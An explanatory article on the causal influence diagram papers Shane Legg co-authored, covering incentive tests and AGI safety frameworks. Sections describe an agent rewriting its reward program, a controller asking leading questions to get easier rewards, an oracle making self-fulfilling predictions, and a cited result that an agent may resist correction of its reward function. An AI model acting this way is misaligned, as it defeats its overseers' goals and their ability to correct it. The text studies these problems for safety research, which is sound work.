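# Shane Legg's co-authored papers on agent incentives and causal influence diagrams

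## The two papers, Legg's part in them, and how to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for what an agent decides, what it tries to maximise, and whatever else affects the outcome. Its arrows show what causes what, and what the agent knows when it decides. Decision analysts have used similar diagrams since the 1970s, mostly to help people make good decisions. In 2019 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, co-authored two papers that use causal influence diagrams to work out what an artificial agent would gain from knowing or influencing.

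Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Legg posted *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* in February 2019 and later revised it. It deals with one agent making one decision, and gives tests that a reader can run on the diagram alone, without knowing any probabilities. Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Legg wrote *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (June 2019) for a safety workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. They drew the main proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, in one notation so that readers could compare them.

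Both papers start from the question of how a goal and an environment together give an agent further aims that nobody specified. In a simple example, a programmer tells a chess program to win, and the rules of the game then make the opponent's queen worth capturing. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that Legg also co-authored, adds the example of a pilot, who has reason to seek a safe altitude, though that altitude differs between a helicopter and an aeroplane. Identifying these further aims therefore requires knowing both the goal and what causes what in the environment, and the diagrams record those causal relationships. The hope is to predict something about a system's behaviour without examining its code, on the assumption that the system is clever enough to do what serves its goal.

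### What is known of Legg's share

Legg's part in the two papers is largely unclear. His name comes last on both. The June paper marks Everitt, Kumar and Krakovna as equal contributors, leaves Legg unmarked, and gives no other details of who did what. The last place on a machine-learning paper often goes to a senior colleague, but the custom is too loose to be strong evidence about any one paper.

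Everitt appears to have driven the work. In a talk at Cambridge on 25 January 2019, *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt (2019) had already set out the February paper's two main questions. A speaker's biography for Everitt (2022) describes him as leading a small DeepMind team on causal approaches to AGI safety. About two years after the first papers, Legg co-signed a blog post with Everitt, Carey and colleagues, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, but its six authors write as "we" throughout. None of these documents attributes a particular definition or theorem to Legg personally, so credit for the ideas belongs to the co-authors jointly.

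After the 2020 paper, Legg co-authored *Agent Incentives* (2021) with Everitt, Carey and colleagues. It was published at AAAI, another major AI conference, and Legg was again the last author. A longer version forms a chapter of Ryan Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). In that version, Legg is fourth of five authors and Everitt is last.

Legg is chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays the *Financial Times*. According to the same article, he also heads the DeepMind Institute jointly with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, which the company launched in September 2026 to study the effects of AGI on society.

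Legg's earlier research is easier to see in the two papers than his own contribution to them. The tests in the February paper assume a perfectly rational agent, one that always picks whatever has the highest expected utility. The paper concedes that this assumption is almost always unrealistic. In defence, it cites *Universal Intelligence*, a 2007 paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter that defines intelligence, roughly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that view, systems move towards perfect rationality as they become more intelligent, so perfect rationality is worth studying even if no system has reached it. That seems a fair defence of the method for very capable systems. It is weaker for a system that is still far from perfectly rational, and the diagram doesn't show how far away a system is.

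Everitt and colleagues also draw on earlier work for their view of what counts as an agent. In the June paper they adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as though it had goals whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Alongside Dennett they cite *Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper on the definition of agency by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Legg. The stance matters in practice because engineers often train a system on rewards, then freeze and release it, after which it receives no reward. Everitt and colleagues grant that its utility is then "a kind of fiction". But the frozen system still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training, so the fiction is still useful for predicting what it does. Words like "knows" and "wants" in this literature are shorthand for predictions of that sort and don't imply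 any view about inner life.

The authors name several limits to this stance. Errors caused by limited reasoning, or by inputs an attacker designed to fool the system, hardly show up in an analysis of rational incentives. It is also not easy to draw a system that starts out pursuing a goal and then stops because of damage or self-modification.

### A one-step decision process

The smallest useful diagram has four nodes: a state (S₁), an action (A₁), the next state (S₂) and a reward (R₂). Everitt, Carey and colleagues use this diagram and these labels to teach the notation in their blog post. For a heating controller, S₁ is the room now, either cold or warm, and A₁ is the controller's choice to heat or not. S₂ is the room an hour later, comfortable or uncomfortable, and R₂ is 1 if it is comfortable and 0 if not.

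Each node is one of three kinds. A₁, drawn as a square, is a decision node, and the agent chooses its value. R₂, drawn as a diamond, is a utility node. The agent is modelled as maximising the value of this node, or the sum if there are several utility nodes. S₁ and S₂, drawn with rounded edges, are chance nodes, a category that covers every other variable, whether or not it is random.

Four arrows join the nodes. S₁ → S₂ and A₁ → S₂ mean that the room's present state and the heating both affect the room's later state. S₂ → R₂ means that the later state determines the reward. S₁ → A₁ is an information link because it points into a decision. It means that the controller observes the room's present state when it chooses, and the June paper draws it as a dotted line. A decision can depend only on the nodes with arrows into it (its "parents").

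The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No arrow runs directly from A₁ to R₂, so the controller can earn reward only through its effect on the room. Someone who suspected that the controller could also tamper with the reward counter would have to draw a different diagram.

A causal influence diagram is a graph in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node is a decision, a utility or a chance variable. Arrows into a decision show what information is available when it is made, and all other arrows show causal influence. In 2020, Carey and colleagues added the rule that no arrow may leave a utility node. Some diagrams in the June paper do have such arrows, because the agent learns from past rewards and information links therefore run from rewards to later decisions.

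The diagram contains no numbers. Computing anything from it requires a probability for each value of each chance and utility node, given the values of its parents. Suppose the room starts cold half the time. A cold room becomes comfortable with probability 0.9 if heated and 0.2 if not. For a warm room, the probabilities are 0.3 if heated and 0.8 if not.

The decision node still lacks a rule, and the rule is the policy, π: it states what the agent does given what it observes. Once someone fills in a policy, every node has its probabilities and the expected utility follows by multiplying along the diagram and adding up the cases:

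E[R₂] = Σ P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · R(s₂)

The sum runs over every combination of starting state, action and next state. With two states to observe and two actions, the controller has four deterministic policies. Always heating yields 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Never heating yields 0.5. Heating only a warm room yields 0.25. Heating only a cold room yields 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, which makes it the optimal policy. Without the information link, the controller can't distinguish cold from warm, so the best it can do is always heat, which yields 0.6.

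All this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. When it doesn't, the February paper adds a node for what is unknown. For example, if the controller doesn't know how well the heater works, the modeller adds a chance node for the heater's quality, with an arrow into S₂ and no information link to A₁. The controller then needs only a prior, a set of starting probabilities over how good the heater might be. In a process with many steps, links from earlier states and rewards to later decisions let the agent learn about that hidden node.

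### Why the arrows have to be causal

A graph can fit the data perfectly and still have an arrow pointing the wrong way. Carey illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that works half the time and grass that is usually healthy when the sprinkler works. If the grass is healthy, there is a 90% chance that the sprinkler is working. An arrow from sprinkler to grass fits those figures, and so does an arrow from grass to sprinkler. The two graphs give different results when someone intervenes. If someone transplants healthy turf into the garden, the chance that the sprinkler is working stays at 50%, because the turf has no effect on the sprinkler. Only the graph with the arrow from sprinkler to grass gives that figure.

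An agent's decision is an intervention of this kind, and so is any change that a designer or user makes to the agent's environment. Older influence diagrams were guaranteed to be causal only downstream of a decision. In the 2019 papers, the whole diagram must be causal, so one can ask what would happen if someone changed any variable in it.

Causal influence diagrams take their decision, chance and utility nodes from Ronald Howard and James Matheson's influence diagrams, along with the practice of judging a policy by its expected utility. The reading of arrows as causes, the method for working out the effects of an intervention, and d-separation come from Judea Pearl's causal graphs.

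### d-separation

Much of the papers' analysis of a diagram depends on whether observing one variable could give us information about another, given what we already know. d-separation tests this using only the arrows. It checks whether what we know blocks every path between the two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. The arrows at a node in the middle of a path can form only three patterns.

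In a chain, X → W → Y, X influences Y through W, and knowing W blocks the path. For example, snow delays a train, and the delay makes a commuter miss a meeting. The snow is evidence about whether the commuter missed the meeting until we learn how late the train was. After that, the snow adds no information, provided it had no other way of affecting the meeting.

A fork, X ← W → Y, has a common cause in the middle. For example, among schoolchildren, bigger shoes go with better reading because older children have bigger feet and read better. Once we know a child's age, shoe size doesn't further help us predict how well the child reads, so here too, knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

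The collider, X → W ← Y, works the other way round. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and the two are ordinarily unrelated. But if the car won't start and we find the tank full, a flat battery becomes the likely cause. A collider therefore blocks the path between X and Y until we learn W or something downstream of it, such as that the car's owner is at the bus stop.

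Carey and colleagues define exactly when a set of known variables Z blocks a path. It does so if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in Z. (A node's descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward.) If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them; otherwise, they are d-connected.

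The heating controller illustrates the rule. Two paths lead from the room's present state S₁ to the reward R₂: S₁ → S₂ → R₂ and S₁ → A₁ → S₂ → R₂. S₂ is the middle of a chain on both paths, so anyone who knows the room's later state S₂ learns nothing more about the reward from S₁. Knowing only the action A₁ blocks the longer path but leaves the shorter one open. S₁ then still matters, because with the heating on, the chance of reward is 0.9 from a cold start and 0.3 from a warm one.

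To illustrate a collider, we can remove the information link and let a coin flip decide the heating. The room's present state and the heating are then independent, because the only path between them, S₁ → S₂ ← A₁, has a collider in the middle. They become dependent once we learn that the room ended up uncomfortable. Given that outcome, the chance that the room started cold is 80% if the heating was off and 12.5% if it was on.

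If two variables are d-separated, they are independent whatever probabilities one puts into the diagram. If they are d-connected, the diagram allows them to be dependent but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if every combination of starting room and heating had given a comfortable room with probability 0.6, the present room and the reward would have been independent despite the open path between them. Carey cites a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that such coincidences are vanishingly rare among all the probabilities one could choose. But engineers don't choose probabilities at random, and may deliberately build such an exact balance into a system.

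## How to find what an agent would want to know or control

The heating controller had an incentive to observe the room's present state because doing so raised its best attainable expected utility by 0.25, from 0.60 to 0.85. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines both of its incentives as gains of this kind.

There is an observation incentive on a variable X if the agent can do better with an information link from X to its decision D than without one:

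V\*(with X → D) > V\*(without X → D)

V\* is the expected utility of the best available policy. All the other probabilities in the diagram stay as they were.

There is an intervention incentive on X if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves as well as choosing its policy π:

max over π and c of V(π, c) > max over π of V(π)

Here c is a new rule for X that replaces the probabilities of X given its parents and leaves every other node unchanged. Control in this sense can mean forcing X to a single value, but it can also mean making X track its parents more faithfully, as when someone repairs a faulty gauge. The decision analysts Ross Shachter and David Heckerman measured the gain as the most that anyone should pay a wizard for such control.

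### A fitness tracker with numbers

The paper's running example is a machine-learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its utility is the person's fitness, and the right intake depends on how active the person is. The system can't observe activity, only a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based solely on that count. In the diagram, arrows run from activity to step count and from step count to distance estimate. Information links run from both readings to the advice, and arrows run from activity and advice to fitness.

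Everitt and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so these numbers are invented. Activity is equally likely to be high or low. The step count matches activity 80% of the time, and the distance estimate copies the step count 90% of the time. Utility is 1 if the calorie advice matches activity and 0 otherwise.

With both readings, the best policy is to follow the step count, which yields 0.80. Without the distance estimate, the best value is still 0.80, because the estimate is only a noisier copy of the step count, which the system already observes. There is therefore no observation incentive on the estimate. Without the step count, the system has to rely on the distance estimate, which matches activity if both readings are faithful (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or if two errors cancel (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The best value is then 0.74, so the step count is worth 0.06. If the system could observe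 activity directly, it would always give the right advice and get 1.00, a gain of 0.20.

Controlling the step count would also yield 1.00, since the system could make the count match activity every time. Forcing the count to a fixed number would lower the best value to 0.50, because the readings would then carry no information. Controlling activity yields 1.00 too, since the system could hold activity at high and always give the advice that suits it. Controlling the distance estimate adds nothing, because the estimate depends only on the step count.

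Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention incentive, and a variable can have both. The incentive is indirect when controlling the variable would help by giving the agent better information, as with the step count. It is direct when control would change the outcome by a path that doesn't pass through the decision, as with activity.

### Reading the incentives off the arrows

The tests give the same answers for the tracker without any of these numbers. For an observation incentive on X, the test (Theorem 9 in the paper) has three steps:

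1. Check that X is not downstream of the decision. An agent can't see the results of a choice before making it, and an information link from X would create a loop.
2. Find the utility nodes that are downstream of the decision. The agent can't affect any others.
3. Treat the decision and all observations other than X as known, and check whether X is d-connected to one of those utility nodes.

In symbols, the third step requires that X ⊥̸ U ∩ desc(D) | {D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {X}. Here U is the set of utility nodes, desc(D) is everything downstream of the decision D, Pa(D) is the set of observations, and ⊥̸ means "is d-connected to". Some choice of probabilities can produce an observation incentive for X if and only if X passes.

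In the tracker diagram, fitness is the only utility node. Activity passes because it has an arrow directly into fitness. The step count passes because it is connected to fitness by the fork step count ← activity → fitness, which is open because the system doesn't observe activity. The distance estimate fails because one of its two paths to fitness runs back through the step count, which the system observes, and the other runs through the decision.

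The paper's diagram also includes the tracker's firmware, with an arrow into the step count. Firmware passes the test because the step count is a collider (firmware → step count ← activity), so seeing it opens the path between firmware and activity. Knowing how reliable a tracker is can help in interpreting its reading.

On a larger diagram, working backwards is easier. You start at a utility node downstream of the decision and move against the arrows, stopping at any known node. At an unknown node, you can turn and follow the arrows forward, and if they lead to a known node, you can turn there and move against the arrows again. Any variable you can reach this way passes, provided it isn't downstream of the decision.

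The test for an intervention incentive (Theorem 14) starts by running the observation test on each observation and deleting the information links from those that fail, which leaves the reduced graph. A node X, which can be anything except the decision, passes if the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node. The original tracker diagram has a directed path from distance estimate to advice to fitness, but deleting the information link from the distance estimate removes that path, so the estimate fails. Activity, step count, firmware and fitness all pass.

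Observation and intervention incentives usually occur together, but Everitt and colleagues extend the example to show how one can exist without the other. If the system knows the firmware completely, learning about the firmware's designer is useless. A more skilful designer would still have made a better tracker, so there is only an intervention incentive. For dirty gym clothes, there is only an observation incentive, because they are evidence of exercise but dirtying them by other means doesn't make anyone fitter.

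### Why the tests work

A test of this kind is sound if every incentive it rules out is impossible. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that the arrows alone can rule out.

The soundness of both tests follows from d-separation. If X fails the observation test, then once the decision and the other observations are fixed, expected utility does not depend on X. The best decision therefore doesn't depend on X either, so an optimal policy can ignore it. If X fails the intervention test, changing X either cannot affect any utility node or can do so only through observations that an optimal policy can ignore.

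Completeness is harder to prove because it requires finding, for every diagram that passes the test, probabilities under which the incentive exists. In the simplest case, a hidden fair coin comes up +1 or −1, X copies it, and utility is the coin's value multiplied by the decision. An agent that sees X can match the coin and get 1 every time, whereas an agent that doesn't averages 0.

If the path from X to the utility node runs through colliders, the proof puts several hidden coins along it. Each observed collider is the product of the two coins beside it, so the agent can tell whether they agree. Starting from X, the agent can work out the coins one by one until it reaches the one that affects utility. Without X, it knows which coins agree but not whether any of them is +1 or −1, so its utility still averages 0.

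For intervention incentives, Everitt and colleagues adapt this construction by making X uninformative until the agent takes control and repairs it. If the path doesn't pass through the decision, they let every node on it copy X. Their 2021 paper again lists the completeness of the observation test among its results.

### Possible incentives and actual ones

Completeness guarantees only that some probabilities produce the incentive, and the actual ones may not. Suppose that 90% of the tracker's users are highly active and the step count is still 80% accurate. Even after a low count, there is a 69% chance that the person is highly active. The best advice is therefore always the advice for high activity, which yields 0.90 with or without the reading. The step count then has no observation incentive, although the arrows in the diagram are the same.

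Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can overestimate incentives. They suggest that Meek's result on the rarity of exact coincidences could probably be adapted to show that almost all probabilities produce whatever incentives the graph allows. The example with active users counts against this, because a whole range of ordinary probabilities gives no incentive there. The system has only two options, and the count is too weak to change which one it chooses, even if the 90% becomes 89% or the 80% becomes 81%.

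The tests are therefore safer for ruling incentives out than for establishing them, and Carey's thesis presents his graphical criteria as ways to rule them out. The tests don't measure the size of an incentive. Activity and step count both pass the observation test, though activity is worth 0.20 and step count 0.06. The tests also depend on having the right diagram. When the structure is uncertain, Everitt and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several plausible diagrams, which is quick because it needs no numbers.

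### Two universities with the same data

The observation test covers variables that the agent never sees, so it can show whether an agent might gain by inferring them. Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a well-known case of possible discrimination. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a higher proportion of men than of women because women applied to more competitive departments.

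One example compares two universities that both use department choice to decide whom to admit. Both want students who perform well. One also wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The other secretly wants to skew the balance of men and women, and uses department choice as a proxy for gender. At both, gender affects admission only through department choice, so the causal route from gender to the decision is the same.

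The incentives differ because the universities have different objectives. At the first university, department choice blocks the path from gender to utility, so there is no incentive to infer gender. At the second, gender affects utility directly, so the incentive is possible. An outsider may not know which objective a university has. Everitt and colleagues reply that developers do know the objective on which they train a machine-learning system. That helps, but they still have to draw the right arrows between the objective, the data and the sensitive attribute.

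### The objection of 2020 and the two new concepts

Carey and colleagues, including Everitt and Legg, objected in 2020 that the two original concepts count things the agent can't observe or control. A chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. A pilot has an observation incentive on altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Similarly, the tracker's system would gain from controlling activity, but no arrow leads from its advice to activity. The 2019 concepts therefore overstate the incentives that shape what an agent does.

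The 2019 paper partly addresses this objection. Taken literally, a diagram implies that an agent can do nothing about a variable that isn't downstream of its decisions, as the paper notes. But diagrams are approximations. A poker player may sneak a look at an opponent's cards, and players have found sequences of moves that make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. This seems a good reason to keep the wider concepts for deciding what to protect, in case the diagram omits a way for the agent to observe or influence something. The objection still holds for predicting behaviour when the diagram is right.

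To define narrower concepts, Carey and colleagues gave each node its own hidden source of chance, so that its parents and that source fully determine its value. In the tracker, for example, the hidden source determines whether a particular step count is right. One can then hold the hidden sources fixed and ask what would have happened if a single variable had been different.

There is a **response incentive** on X if every optimal policy would change its decision in some case when X changes. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be a value x and an outcome of chance ε such that

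D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where D_x is the decision that the policy makes when someone sets X to x. The policy itself stays fixed. The graph allows this incentive if the reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision, and the decision has a directed path to a utility node.

In the tracker example with the original numbers, if an active person's step count is correct, making that person inactive changes the count, which changes the advice. Activity and the step count therefore both have response incentives, but the distance estimate doesn't because the optimal policy ignores it. If the tracker breaks and neither reading reaches the system, knowing whether the person is active would still raise the best value from 0.50 to 1.00, so the observation incentive on activity remains. Its response incentive disappears because changes in activity can no longer affect the advice.

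The second new concept covers variables that the agent can influence and through which it can affect its utility. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Let U(X_d) be the total utility if X took that value while everything else went on as under the agent's actual decision. There is an **instrumental control incentive** on X if, for every optimal policy, there are some observations pa that the agent might make and some alternative decision d such that

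E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the incentive to control a variable X by splitting the agent's decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. The graph allows the incentive if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through X or ends at X.

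In the tracker diagram, only fitness passes this test, because the advice doesn't affect activity, step count or firmware. A less trivial case adds a node for the person's diet between advice and fitness, and assumes that the person follows the advice. After a high step count, the system gives the advice meant for high activity, and the expected utility is 0.80. If the person ate as though the advice had been for low activity, the expected utility would be 0.20. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on diet. The advice is supposed to work through diet, so this kind of incentive isn't a fault in itself.

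Response incentives also lead to a different conclusion about the universities. Matt Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if changing a protected attribute, such as gender, would not have changed the decision. Carey and colleagues prove that some optimal policy meets this standard exactly when there is no response incentive on the attribute. Both universities could fail to meet it, since gender affects department choice and both have reason to respond to that choice.

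Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests and counting a problem as giving an unfair incentive only if the attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. Their example is a system that predicts car accidents from address and marital status. In their diagram, race affects the prediction only through address and has no observation incentive, so the problem gives no unfair incentive under the combined test. That result would change if race also affected recorded accidents in a way the diagram omits.

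All these tests assume one agent making one decision. An analyst with a larger problem can hold the other decisions fixed or treat a whole policy as a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out drawbacks in both. Holding the other decisions fixed leaves out how other agents react. They may act more cautiously once they know this agent has more information, and the extra information can then lower its expected utility. Treating a policy as one decision works only for a single agent, and it hides which decision an incentive belongs to.

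The 2021 paper, *Agent Incentives*, kept all four concepts but renamed three. Observation and intervention incentives became value of information and value of control, the established terms in decision analysis. Carey and colleagues' "control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive". Everitt and colleagues explain in their blog post that the longer name refers to control as a means to utility, not control that arises as a side effect. The last column of the table applies each test to the original tracker diagram, including firmware.

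| Name since 2021 | Earlier name | The graph allows it on X if | Tracker variables that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observation incentive (2019) | X is not downstream of the decision and is d-connected to a utility node that is, given the decision and the other observations | Activity, step count, firmware |
| Value of control | Intervention incentive (2019) | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node | Activity, step count, firmware, fitness |
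| Response incentive | Same name since 2020 | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision, and the decision has one to a utility node | Activity, step count, firmware |
| Instrumental control incentive | Control incentive (2020) | A directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through X or ends there | Fitness |

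## How to draw and compare proposals for safe AGI

The February paper's tests start from a finished diagram. In the June paper, Everitt and colleagues draw the diagrams themselves, for what they call safety frameworks: ways of building, training or placing an AI system that are meant to expose or solve a safety problem. They leave out the details of training algorithms, which can hide patterns that very different systems share. Their method comes down to five steps:

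1. Choose the variables. Most diagrams need the state of the world, the agent's actions and the rewards at each time step, plus whatever the proposal adds, such as human feedback. Three time steps are enough to show the repeating pattern.
2. Mark the decisions and the rewards. If there are several agents, give each its own colour.
3. Add information links from whatever the agent observes before each decision. If a robot sees only a camera image, the link comes from the image and not from the state of the world.
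4. Add the causal arrows. There should be a directed path from X to Y exactly when changing X from outside could change Y.
5. Trace every directed path from an agent's decisions to its rewards. The agent may gain by influencing any variable along the way, so ask of each one whether the designer intended that.

### What to split, merge and leave out

These rules still leave the modeller some choices, such as how much to put in a single node. Suppose the heating controller's state node covers both the room and the program that computes the reward. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ then stands for both warming the room and rewriting the program, and a reader can't tell the two apart. Splitting the node in two shows the route through the program separately, but makes the diagram more crowded.

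The modeller also chooses which variables to leave out. In reward modelling, a system learns from human feedback what to reward. Everitt and colleagues leave the learned model out of their diagram and run arrows straight from the feedback to the reward. They can't leave out the person's preferences, because these are a common cause of all the feedback. Someone who rates a cool bedroom highly on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, although the first rating doesn't cause the second. Without a node for preferences, the diagram wouldn't show why the ratings agree. A modeller may therefore leave out a variable only if the remaining arrows account for every dependence between the remaining variables.

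Some proposals use earlier AI systems to help train later ones. Everitt and colleagues treat the earlier systems as part of the process that produces the feedback. They found that drawing them as agents with their own rewards complicated the diagram without adding much insight. As a result, readers can't use the diagram to check the earlier systems' incentives.

### A reward function that the agent can change

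The heating controller's first diagram assumed a fixed reward function. In practice, the reward comes from a program on some computer, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it. To allow for this, Everitt and colleagues add a node for the reward function at each time step: Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on. The reward at step 2 becomes

R₂ = R(S₂; Θ₂)

so it depends on the state and on the reward function in force at the time. An arrow runs from A₁ to Θ₂, which creates a path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ that bypasses the room.

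Suppose, as an invented addition to the example, that the controller can spend the hour rewriting the program so that it always gives a reward of 1, while the heating stays off. The best policy that leaves the program alone yields 0.85, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise the reward it receives, would get more reward by rewriting the program.

The alternative is current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The agent predicts what each plan would do to the world, then scores the predictions with its current reward function. In the diagram, the reward depends on Θ₁ instead of Θ₂. Θ₁ comes before the agent's action, so the agent can't affect it, and the path through the reward function is gone.

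In a cold room, rewriting the program now scores only 0.2, the chance that the room becomes comfortable without heating, while heating scores 0.9. In a warm room, rewriting scores 0.8, the same as leaving the heating off. This agent never gains by rewriting the program, but in a warm room it also has no reason to avoid doing so.

Current-RF optimisation also requires an agent that can predict the consequences of its plans and knows its own reward function. When the agent makes several decisions in a row, a later reward function may lead it to undo its earlier work. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that plans for this may try to stop its user from correcting the reward function.

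### Learning what people want

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function needs a good reward function from the start, and these are hard to write outside games. Two frameworks instead have the agent learn what a person wants, and they sound much alike when described in words.

In reward modelling, the person gives feedback, for example by comparing two attempts at a task or by demonstrating it. A learned model M turns the feedback D into rewards:

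Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

The feedback depends on the person's preferences, Θᴴ, and on what the agent has done so far. The preferences affect the reward only through the feedback.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person and the agent act in the same environment and try to maximise the same rewards, but only the person knows what the rewards are. The agent must infer them from the person's actions. In the diagram, the arrows run directly from preferences to rewards. The agent observes the person's actions, which affect the next state but don't change what counts as a reward. The agent never sees the rewards, so it may not know how well it did even at the end.

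The difference matters in the following example, which uses invented numbers. A controller can ask the occupant whether they want the bedroom warm or cool. Half of all occupants want it warm, and the other half want it cool. Occupants answer a neutral question honestly but always answer "warm" to a leading question. The controller succeeds 90% of the time when it tries to make the room warm and 60% of the time when it tries to make it cool. A failed attempt leaves the room neither warm nor cool.

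With reward modelling, the controller receives a reward of 1 if the room matches the answer. The neutral question gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The leading question gives 0.90, because the occupant then always asks for the easier job. The question affects the reward through the answer, along the path A₁ → D₁ → R₂.

With CIRL, the controller earns 1 if the room matches what the occupant really wants. The neutral question still yields 0.75. The controller learns nothing from the leading question, so its best option afterward is to warm the room, which suits half the occupants and yields 0.45. It therefore asks the neutral question.

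This result requires the controller to know that leading questions always get "warm". If the designer had built in the assumption that people always answer truthfully, the controller would expect 0.75 from either question and have no reason to avoid the leading one. It also couldn't learn of the mistake from its rewards, since it never sees them. As Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on reward tampering, the designer has to specify how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. CIRL removes the incentive to distort the feedback only if that specification is right. Both diagrams also assume the agent can't change people's preferences, so neither covers a system that does.

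### Answers that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can still gain by influencing the world, even though it seems safer than one that acts in the world. This happens if events after people read an answer determine whether it was correct. In ordinary supervised learning, the system has nothing to gain this way because it trains on examples whose correct answers don't depend on what it says. In the February paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system earns its reward. The path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward.

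The table uses invented numbers for a firm in this position. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

| Answer | Correct if people read it | Expected reward if read | Correct if nobody reads it | Expected reward if unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The firm will fail" | 99% | 0.98 | 5% | −0.90 |
| "The firm will survive" | 97% | 0.94 | 95% | 0.90 |

An ordinary question-answering system receives its reward after people have read its answer, so it chooses "fail", which brings 0.04 more reward. That answer raises the firm's chance of failing from 3% to 99%.

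Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. The February paper sets out a training procedure based on a biased coin, which someone flips after submitting the question:

- **Heads (read mode):** people read the answer, and the system gets 0 whether or not it was correct.
- **Tails (reward mode):** nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine compares the two and gives the system 1 or −1.

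Suppose the coin comes up tails one time in ten. "Survive" is then worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09, and "fail" is worth −0.09, so the oracle prefers "survive". Changing the coin's bias would change the size of these figures but not their order.

Read mode removes the arrows into the reward, and reward mode removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at once. However, it must not be able to tell how the coin landed before it answers. If it knew it was in read mode, it would have no reason to give a good answer, because every answer would be worth 0.

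The June paper represents the same idea without a coin. Its diagram includes two copies of the world, one as it is and one as it would be if nobody read the answer, and only the second copy affects the reward.

The oracle's answers are accurate for a world in which nobody reads them, so they can be wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this effect by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a forecast of 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for those people read.

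*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes this an objection of principle. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world". One could instead ask for a forecast that remains true once people have read it, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, announcing either a 10% or a 90% chance that a startup will succeed makes the announced figure correct, so a system that picks one is deciding the founder's future. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule that leaves it no choice.

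The objection matters little for the firm in the table, because either answer nearly always comes true once read. It matters more when reading the answer greatly changes the outcome, and most for warnings, which people want to hear so that they can prevent what the oracle predicts.

Reward mode also requires that people not learn the answer some other way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids hiding real answers by having the oracle plan in an imagined world where the screen is always blank. But the oracle then has to predict how people react to a blank screen without having seen them do so.

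More recent proposals also aim to separate predictions from their effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI what would happen if its output had no influence on reality. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply the separation to training. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers never serve as a reward signal, though it may still forecast them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, training is unlikely to produce one. The design is not yet complete because they only list requirements for the step that prepares the data.

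### Debate, amplification and AI services

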